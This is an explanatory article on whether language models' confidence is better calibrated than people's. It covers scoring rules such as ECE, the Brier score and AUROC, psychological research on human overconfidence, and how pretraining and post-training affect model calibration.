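# Are language models' intuitions better calibrated than people's?

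## What does it mean to be well calibrated, and how is it scored?

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. A person who gives a probability for every answer in a quiz is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, about 60% of those at 60%, and so on. Meteorologists worked out much of the scoring, because nobody can judge a forecast of a 30% chance of rain from a single day. Psychologists have long used similar scores to study people's confidence in their answers, and machine-learning researchers now apply them to AI.

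Large language models (LLMs) power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They answer fluently whether or not they are right, so readers need some signal of how likely an error is to know what to check. People's feeling of being sure or unsure is such a signal, though a flawed one. The question here is whether models' confidence tracks their accuracy more closely than people's does when both answer immediately, without looking anything up. Experiments can at least narrow that question, but the result depends a good deal on the score used, and one common score can be perfect for a judge who has no idea which answers are wrong.

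### Two respondents

Confidence here means the probability that a judge assigns to an answer being correct. Suppose two people take the same 100-question quiz and state their confidence after each answer. Respondent A is 90% confident in 50 answers and gets 40 of them right, and is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 right. Respondent B states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70 right, the same total as A.

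A calibration curve plots confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence. A's curve has two points. Its point at 60% confidence is on the diagonal, since 30 of those 50 answers were right. Its point at 90% is below the diagonal, since only 80% of those answers were right. B's curve is a single point on the diagonal, at 70% confidence and 70% right.

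A's sheet is more useful to a teacher who has time to check only half of the answers, even though B looks like the better judge. With A's sheet, the teacher can check the 50 answers at 60% and find 20 of the 30 mistakes. B gave every answer the same number, so the teacher would have to choose half at random and would find about 15.

A has discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and B lacks it. Psychologists also call this resolution or relative accuracy, and they call calibration absolute accuracy. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) complain in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* that much of the earlier work on LLMs did not systematically assess both discrimination and calibration.

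### Four scores

The simplest score is a subtraction:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

A's average confidence is 0.75 and A's accuracy is 0.70, which makes an overconfidence of 0.05. B's is 0. A negative result means underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) makes the comparison group by group. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

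ECE = Σ (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A's ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05, and B's is 0. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it cannot distinguish an overconfident judge from an underconfident one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence alongside ECE.

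The third score came out of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. Write p for the confidence in an answer and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then, over N answers,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

and lower is better. A's 40 right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the 10 wrong ones 0.81 each. The 30 right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 20.5, so A scores 0.205. B scores 0.21. (Brier's original adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the modern figure.)

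A judge gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the judge states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The judge controls only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q. If B had claimed 90% throughout, the score would have risen to 0.25, and claiming 100% would have raised it to 0.30.

The Brier score also comes apart into pieces, which helps to explain why A beats B despite the worse calibration. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out the split, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

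Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both respondents. The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over all answers. It is 0.005 for A and 0 for B. Resolution is the squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged the same way. A's two bins have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, each 0.1 from the overall 0.7, so A's resolution is 0.01. B's resolution is 0. Compared with B, A loses 0.005 on calibration and gains 0.01 on resolution.

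A separate score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures discrimination. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes it as the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as half. A's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 of them, the wrong one does in 300, and 1,000 are ties, so the AUROC is (800 + 500) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.62. B's pairs are all ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge who always gave right answers more confidence than wrong ones would score 1.

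The name AUROC refers to the area under a curve. Each point on the curve shows the shares of right and wrong answers that lie above a given confidence cut-off. With a cut-off of 75%, for example, 57% of A's right answers lie above it (the hits), as do 33% of A's wrong answers (the false alarms). The area under the line through all such points is again 0.62. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a general tendency to report high or low confidence doesn't affect AUROC. *Measuring metacognitive performance* stresses this as an advantage over simple correlations between confidence and accuracy.

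In the table, the middle column shows A's answers after somebody who has studied A's record reads every "90%" as "80%".

| Score | A | A, corrected | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Researchers make the same correction to models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidences that models stated in words had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. A correction fitted on a separate set of questions cut this to between 0.005 and 0.032. The models' AUROC was low, at 0.53 to 0.60, and no such correction could change it, because relabelling confidences leaves their order the same. Relabelling would not help B either. Miscalibration is therefore fairly easy to correct without changing the model, if similar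 questions with known answers are available.

### Perfect calibration without knowledge

Anyone who knows their overall accuracy can get an ECE of zero the way B does, by stating that figure as their confidence every time, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Meteorologists have long known this. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could do no better than say 30% each time. That forecaster scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, equivalent to B's 0.21. Brier added that a close match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are, since the most useful ones are generally near 0% or 100%. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) also notes that reliable forecasts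 are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

Real models come close to B. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several confidence signals from small models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the same 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. The signals included the confidence a model stated in words, converted to probabilities, and the agreement among ten answers to the same question. Stated confidence had a much better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. But it stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 50%. Agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so choosing by ECE alone would have meant choosing the less informative signal.

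A small benchmark on bird taxonomy had the same problem, which its creator noticed. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic how many members a given genus, family or order of birds has. Each model gave three estimates: a middle one, a low one that the true number should fall below only 10% of the time, and a high one that it should exceed only 10% of the time. The correct answers came from a standard world list of birds. Taxonomists keep splitting and merging species, so a model ought to know roughly how large a group is without being certain.

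GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was the best-calibrated model by ECE. DanRKAlex calls this a misranking. GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy were both flat and happened to coincide, as with respondent B. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the average size of the errors. Using a wider range of confidence values is not strong evidence of better calibration either, since the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct values than Sonnet 5 and was worse calibrated. The benchmark had only 54 items per model, and DanRKAlex estimates that it would take over 3,000 to separate Sonnet 5 from Opus, so the order at the top means little.

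ECE is more misleading when accuracy is high. A judge who is right 97% of the time and always claims 100% has an ECE of only 0.03. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this weakness but still reports the score. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images. On clean images, the calibration plots for one model's stated confidence and internal confidence looked the same, but the AUROCs of the two signals on the same predictions differed by more than 0.4.

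A person can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. Fleming and Lau imagine a subject who is right 60% of the time, and who is 90% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one. Her AUROC is 1, so anyone who learned that her 80% means "wrong" could tell exactly which answers were right. But her overconfidence is 0.26, and her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would get by giving 60% to every answer.

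### Bins, luck and the choice of questions

If 35 of A's 50 answers at 60% were right instead of 30, average confidence would still be 0.75 and accuracy would also be 0.75, so overconfidence would be zero. But A would be ten points overconfident on the more confident answers and ten points underconfident on the 60% answers. ECE would be 0.10 with two bins, but zero with all 100 answers in one bin. This cancelling matters in practice because of the hard-easy effect, a tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

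Errors also cancel between people. Cash and colleagues had 502 Americans predict a week's professional football games and then estimate how many of their predictions would be right. As a group, the participants got 60.6% right and expected 58.7%, but the average individual missed their own score by 15.7 percentage points. Luck accounts for a fair part of that, because over 15 games even someone with a steady 60% chance per game will stray from 60% by about 10 points on average. Pooling also lowered discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.52 for everyone's predictions together and an average of 0.62 for the individual AUROCs, probably because one person says 70% where another would say 90%.

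ECE is especially sensitive to chance because it ignores the sign of each gap, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of offsetting one another. A perfectly calibrated person who used A's two confidence levels on 100 questions would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, so A's 0.05 is weak evidence of miscalibration. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) tested this effect on a simulated image classifier that was perfectly calibrated by construction. They drew 200 answers, sorted them into 15 equal-width bins, computed the ECE, and repeated this a million times. The scores were well above zero. They found that the bias is largest when the model is perfectly calibrated.

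More bins give a finer curve but leave fewer answers in each, and the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers rather than bins of equal width, but Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an eleventh bin for claims of exactly 100%. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the number of bins from 10 to 15 on the same data, the ECE of one of their signals, read from a model's internal state, rose from 0.034 to 0.050.

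This makes it risky to compare an ECE from a psychology experiment with one from a model benchmark. The football study had 12 to 16 predictions per person, while one of the question sets that Michael and colleagues gave to models has 3,270 questions. Discrimination scores are also unreliable when there are few trials. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of discrimination on existing data by computing each person's score twice, once from the odd trials and once from the even trials. The two scores correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 trials, and at 0.86 with 100.

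Another weakness of AUROC is that it depends on how hard the task is. If every answer is a pure guess, nobody can tell which ones are right. As questions get easier, AUROC tends to rise, even though the judge's self-knowledge is presumably the same. Rahnev reports a difference of 2.29 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, a huge effect by the standards of psychology. Dividing the AUROC by the value that theory predicts for the judge's accuracy changes the effect to −0.39, a slight overcorrection.

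The mix of questions also affects discrimination. Suppose A's 50 answers at 90% were all about geography and the 50 at 60% were all about opera. A then has no discrimination within either subject, and the 0.62 comes entirely from knowing that opera is harder. That is real knowledge, but it is less impressive than sensing that a particular answer is wrong.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, through the outcome variance. A model that gets 90% of questions right and assigns 90% confidence to every answer scores 0.09, far better than A, even though it has no discrimination. Models now often know more than the people they are compared with, so a model's lower Brier score may reflect its greater knowledge rather than better confidence estimates. A fair comparison needs the same questions for both sides, and measures of calibration and discrimination alongside accuracy.

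### How a language model answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, often partly at random, and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a token probability of 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.10.

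Researchers use these probabilities as confidences, although strictly they concern the next piece of text, not the truth of an answer. A model can also write out its confidence, as a number or in words. This stated confidence is itself a string of tokens, and nothing guarantees that a written "85%" matches the probability the model gave to its answer.

Developers first train a model only to predict text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its probabilities fit a vast collection of writing. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program has checked. Base models and assistants differ when researchers ask them how confident they are. Ghosh and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter base model five confidence labels, ranging from certainty to having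 no idea, and it used almost only the two extremes.

A reasoning model is further trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training rewards the attempts whose final answer a program can verify as correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of confidence in such a model. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves questions like the one it was given. Afterwards, it can use the whole chain of reasoning as evidence to estimate whether its answer is correct.

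### Intuition in a person and in a model

In this comparison, an intuition is an answer and a confidence reached without step-by-step reasoning, calculation or look-up. When a person sees the question, an answer comes to mind along with a feeling of being sure or unsure. A model does the equivalent when it answers directly, without writing out a chain of reasoning, and gives its confidence the same way.

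*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before they solved a problem and again afterwards. In mathematics, the AUROC of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.50, which is chance level, before solving to 0.79 afterwards. Studies that let models reason first therefore measure something other than intuition. These include the study by Michael and colleagues, who told the models to work step by step on all but one of their question sets.

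The analogy between a model's intuition and a person's is loose even when the model writes out no reasoning. People draw on how it felt to answer, such as how easily a name came to mind or how uneasy they were while searching for it. Cash and colleagues consider it almost certain that chatbots lack such cues, because they lack the experience behind them. Chatbots can instead learn from text which kinds of question tend to be hard. The psychologists say their argument is theoretical, and a token probability might partly substitute for fluency. A low probability on every candidate answer resembles a person's failure to recall a name. The model's stated confidence may or may not reflect that signal.

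A model's intuition also has a different origin from a person's, because its quick answers draw on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, much of it the product of people's slow thinking. Human intuition is also harder to isolate. An experimenter can stop a model from writing out its reasoning but can only hurry a person, as Cash and colleagues did in a drawing game that allowed 15 seconds per sketch.

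## How well calibrated are people's intuitive judgements?

Most of the evidence on human calibration comes from quizzes. Usually, an experimenter asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. The participant picks one and states the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Participants can deliberate, but a question such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970 leaves them little to work out.

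### General-knowledge quizzes

People are usually overconfident in these quizzes. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that answers given with 70% confidence are typically right about 60% of the time, and answers given with 90% confidence about 75% of the time. Participants were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain, yet they were willing to bet money on those answers.

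The pattern doesn't seem to depend much on who takes the quiz. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) compared the calibration curves of 40 American military personnel, 19 employees of a research institute and a group of British undergraduates. The curves were very similar, and all showed gross overconfidence.

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff also published their own experiments on whether people who know more are better judges of how much they know. In some nearly impossible tasks, participants tried to tell European children's drawings from Asian children's, and to predict from stock-market charts whether each share would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53% and 47% right, close to chance, and their confidence did not predict their accuracy. In another task, participants who had studied ten labelled samples of European and American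 handwriting classified 71% of new samples correctly. They were much better calibrated than a group who had studied unlabelled samples and got 51% right.

The two psychologists then gave general-knowledge questions to 50 graduate students and separated the best students from the worst and the easy questions from the hard. Average confidence was 86% when the best students answered easy questions and 68% when the worst students answered hard ones. Accuracy differed more than confidence did, with the best students clearly underconfident on the easy questions and the worst clearly overconfident on the hard ones. Calibration was good for the other two combinations. The worst students got 85% of the easy questions right with an average confidence of 82%, and the best got 69% of the hard questions right with an average confidence of 71%.

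Across 16 of their experiments, average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, while accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so participants noticed how hard a task was but adjusted their confidence too little. This is the hard-easy effect, and it also occurs outside trivia. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, psychology students, trainees and experienced clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident, but on the easy profiles they got 87% right with an average confidence of 83%.

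### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence is often much worse when people answer with a range. Someone who doesn't know the length of the Nile can still give a low and a high figure and be 98% sure that the truth lies between them. If they are well calibrated, the truth should fall outside the range 2% of the time over many such questions. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard Business School for ranges like this, the truth fell outside them 46% of the time. Another group gave values they considered "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high", and the truth fell outside those 38% of the time.

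People gave ranges that were too narrow even when they had relevant data. In a 1973 experiment, 31 people answered 14 questions with the historical record in front of them. For example, when asked about the consumer price index at the end of 1970, they had the figure for every quarter since 1962. The truth still fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest values in the record as their range.

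Later research has found the same bias. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. They conclude that people are aware of gaps in their knowledge but don't know how to allow for them.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) argues that psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three different errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five questions right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others, like a student who believes he came top when half the class beat him. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, as when someone's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time.

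A two-option quiz cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer also means expecting too high a score. Moore and Healy therefore asked about whole quizzes. Each of their 82 participants took 18 ten-question quizzes and, before and after each one, gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. A payment rule similar to the Brier score rewarded honest probabilities. The table shows the averages after participants took each quiz but before they saw the answers. The overplacement column accounts for real differences in score.

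| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

After hard quizzes, participants overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than other people. Both errors reversed after easy quizzes. Only overprecision, or being too sure that one's estimates are accurate, appeared at every level of difficulty. On average, participants were 90.5% sure that their ranges contained the actual score, but only 73.1% of the ranges did. The share was lowest before the quiz, when participants knew least about it, at 55.1%, and rose to 85.6% immediately afterwards.

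### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, examined how much of the pattern could come from random error in people's judgements. For example, an invented respondent, C, takes a quiz and gets 45 of 50 easy questions and 30 of 50 hard ones right. C misjudges whether a question is easy or hard one time in five.

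So 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones feel easy to C, who gets 36 + 6 = 42 of those 50 right, or 84%. The other 10 easy questions and 40 hard ones feel hard, and C gets 9 + 24 = 33 of those 50 right, or 66%. If C knows these success rates from experience and states 84% whenever a question feels easy and 66% whenever it feels hard, C is perfectly calibrated.

Now an experimenter sorts the questions by their real difficulty. C's average confidence on the easy questions is (40 × 84% + 10 × 66%) ÷ 50, or about 80%, but C got 90% of them right. On the hard questions, C's average confidence is about 70%, but C got 60% right. C is underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 10 on the hard ones, even though C has no wish to boast. If the quiz had contained only the hard questions and C had expected the usual mixture, C would have looked overconfident overall.

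Noise in the reported numbers has a similar effect. Suppose C's stated confidence is also off by 9 points, up or down at random. C now reports 93%, 75% or 57%. The answers at 93% are right only 84% of the time, and those at 57% are right 66% of the time. The calibration curve is too flat, with overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom, although average confidence still equals accuracy. Erev and colleagues set out to explain why researchers who sorted judgements by the true probability had generally found people too cautious, while those who sorted them by stated confidence had found people too sure.

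Moore and Healy add the person's expectations to this account. After a quiz, people have only a rough impression of how they did, so it is sensible to combine it with what they expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w is larger when the impression is less reliable. Participants expected to score 5.36 on average. After the hard quizzes, their estimates were about 17% of the way from their true score to that expectation, compared with about 6% after the easy quizzes. The difference makes sense because it is easier to tell that you know the capital of the United States than whether your guess about a best-selling album was right. People know even less about how others did, so they rely more on expectation when estimating others' scores. That would explain why participants thought others had beaten them on the hard quizzes.

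### Objections and other explanations

C's overconfidence is zero over the whole quiz, so this kind of noise cannot explain why people would be overconfident on a fair sample of questions. Some psychologists have replied that quizzes are not fair samples, because quiz writers like surprising answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues themselves warned about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people get wrong. Gerd Gigerenzer and others proposed choosing questions at random from a familiar category instead, and overconfidence falls when experimenters do this.

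However, Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains with representative questions, and Sieck (2007) cites work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky that reached a similar conclusion. Sieck also describes an experiment in which participants learned at the start how they had done on a few especially hard questions and were then less overconfident on the rest. This suggests that people start a quiz with an assumption about how hard it will be, as C did.

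Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had checked whether the hard-easy effect came from sorting the questions into hard and easy after people had answered them. They gave 50 hard questions to one new group and 50 easy questions to another, and the curves matched those from the mixed quiz. So sorting didn't cause the effect, but noise could still explain it, because C would also do badly on an all-hard quiz that looked ordinary.

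Another critic, Harvey, objected that supporters of the noise account seemed to mean something quite different by overconfidence from what psychologists had set out to explain. The dispute continued in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a critique of Erev and colleagues. Noise explains the hard-easy effect well, but it is a weaker explanation for 98% ranges that miss nearly half the time, because random error should make some ranges too wide and others too narrow.

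Self-flattery, a more familiar explanation, does not fit the evidence well. Researchers have often treated overestimation and overplacement as two signs of it, but it should raise both, and on hard quizzes people overestimate their own scores while ranking themselves too low against others. In a study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. People also overestimate their risk of dying in the coming year, an error that does not flatter them.

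People seem to believe their overprecise judgements, since they bet on them and remain overprecise when honesty is rewarded. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes experiments by Albert Mannes and Don Moore in which more confident participants adjusted their estimates less in response to feedback and to the consequences of mistakes, which suggests that their confidence was sincere. Motives may still affect calibration. Among 56 students taking a psychology exam, those who feared failure more tended to be worse calibrated (a correlation of 0.36), but fear of failure was unrelated to whether they were over- or underconfident.

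### Where the feeling of confidence comes from

Cash and colleagues summarise the psychologist Asher Koriat's argument that people judge their own performance from three kinds of cues. Intrinsic cues are features of the task, such as some kinds of words being harder to memorise than others. Extrinsic cues come from the circumstances. For example, people remember words from the end of a list better than words from the middle, and someone who knows this can adjust for it. Mnemonic cues are the feelings of ease or unease that come with answering.

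These cues make people's confidence reasonably accurate, but they can mislead. Ease of recall is useful because people have usually met true facts more often than false ones. But it probably misleads people on the potato question, because Ireland comes to mind at once for reasons unrelated to where the plant originated. Mnemonic cues matter most for questions of fact and less for predictions, since nobody could remember the answer to a prediction.

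Another proposal, by the psychologist Gordon Pitz, is that people judge their uncertainty partly by how many routes to an answer they can think of. Someone who knows little may find only one route, and so feel little doubt. Pitz asked participants to divide the possible values of a quantity into three ranges that they considered equally likely. The truth should then fall in the middle range a third of the time. It did so for 23% of questions about the populations of countries, 27% about the heights of well-known buildings and 47% about the ages of famous people, the topic Pitz presumed participants knew most about.

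### Why there is no single human level

The way a question is asked can affect calibration as much as its difficulty does. In 1975, David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards asked some participants for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, and the true value fell outside 34% of the time. Others gave probabilities for values that the experimenters had chosen, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. The 98% ranges implied by those probabilities missed the true value 5% of the time. Each group had seven to nine people, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap is large.

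Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's idea of anchoring may explain why people give ranges that are too narrow but probabilities that are too cautious. When people must name a range, they start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. When they must supply a probability, they may start from 50% and again move too little.

Calibration also depends on the setting. In one college exam, 20 students gave probabilities for all four options of each question. They gave one option 100% on 77% of the questions, and 98.7% of those answers were right. Answers given with certainty were right far more often than in the general-knowledge quizzes, presumably because the students had studied the material and found the questions easy.

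Expertise improves calibration less than one might expect, although weather forecasters are a well-known exception. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, the students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on the psychology questions. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong answers, and their resolution (how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones) was about as low.

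A person's level of overconfidence may vary from task to task. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guesses about weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how the experimenter measures it.

A comparison between people and language models therefore needs to use the same questions in the same format. Even then, questions that are hard for people may be easy for a model. If people get 60% of a quiz right and a model gets 90%, the hard-easy effect alone could make the people overconfident and the model underconfident, just as C was overconfident on one half of a quiz and underconfident on the other. Comparing people and models on questions where they are about equally accurate would remove much of this problem.

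## Why might predicting text produce calibrated confidence, and what does later training do to it?

Weather forecasters, the well-known exception to human overconfidence, state their confidence as a number every day and soon find out what happened. A base model gets similar feedback in training. At each token of the training text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that comes next.

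### Why it pays to match the text

The program scores each prediction by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Suppose a continuation follows some phrase with frequency q, and the model gives it probability p. If all other continuations count as one alternative, then

expected log loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

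The slope of this curve is (p − q) ÷ [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The loss is therefore lowest at p = q. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example.

For example, suppose 70% of the texts that continue "The capital of Australia is" name Canberra and 30% name Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 50% has an expected loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The loss falls to 0.61 at 70%, then rises to 0.76 at 90% and 1.39 at 99%.

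The example also shows that the argument has a limit, because log loss calibrates a model to what people write rather than to what is true. Canberra is the capital, so a model that gave it 99% would be more accurate about geography, but its loss would be more than twice as high. A misconception that appears in 30% of texts gets a probability of 30%, just as a true statement would. *Innovation* (2026) describes a theoretical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that can occur in the documents.

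Models can do more than match how often each answer appears in their training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models whose training text contained each problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would favour the right answer 50% of the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) favoured the right answer 59% of the time, but models a third of that size or smaller did no better than chance. Popular misconceptions are a harder case because many texts repeat the same error.

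Models may also learn which sources to trust. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that they learn the features shared by writers who are reliable on many subjects. But *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models as they trained, using common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as a day on Mercury being longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what sounded true, and did not steadily improve with more training.

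On ordinary trivia, calibration to text and calibration to truth should be nearly the same. Most texts that mention the winner of a famous race name the right person, so a model's uncertainty comes mainly from having been trained on too few of them. The two kinds of calibration differ on questions that people often get wrong, such as those in *TruthfulQA* (2021), where the largest models of the time tended to be the least truthful.

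Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must make some errors, even if its training text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but then its probabilities would no longer match the text.

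### From tokens to whole answers

Good calibration on tokens doesn't guarantee good calibration on answers. In a multiple-choice test, the answer can be a single token, such as A or B. But in free text, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and its probability is spread over all of them. A model could also be overconfident in its trivia answers and underconfident elsewhere, yet be well calibrated on average across all tokens.

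Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain when calibration should carry over. They sample 50 answers to a question and group them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence in this sense on many questions but gets only 60% of them right. If it reduced the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer, so that the total fell from 70% to 60%, the part of its log loss that depends on this total would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

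They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it must change the probability of the first token, before it has produced an answer. This improvement is therefore easy to learn only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how often it will end up with each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. The team has only partial proofs for these two steps, so the theory depends partly on experiments.

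The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. These results give some support to the idea of a well-calibrated intuition, because the theory applies best to immediate answers. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident.

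The team also tested the condition directly on school mathematics problems. They trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers that a base model would give. Models for which the add-on worked well were also better calibrated. The team acknowledges that the theory does not cover questions about common misconceptions, because such questions are too unlike the training text.

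### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence on post-training is a pair of calibration plots for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots cover multiple-choice questions and use the probability of the token A, B, C or D as the model's confidence. The base model was well calibrated, and the version trained further with reinforcement learning (training by reward) was clearly worse. Newer models could still be better calibrated than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at the same confidence.

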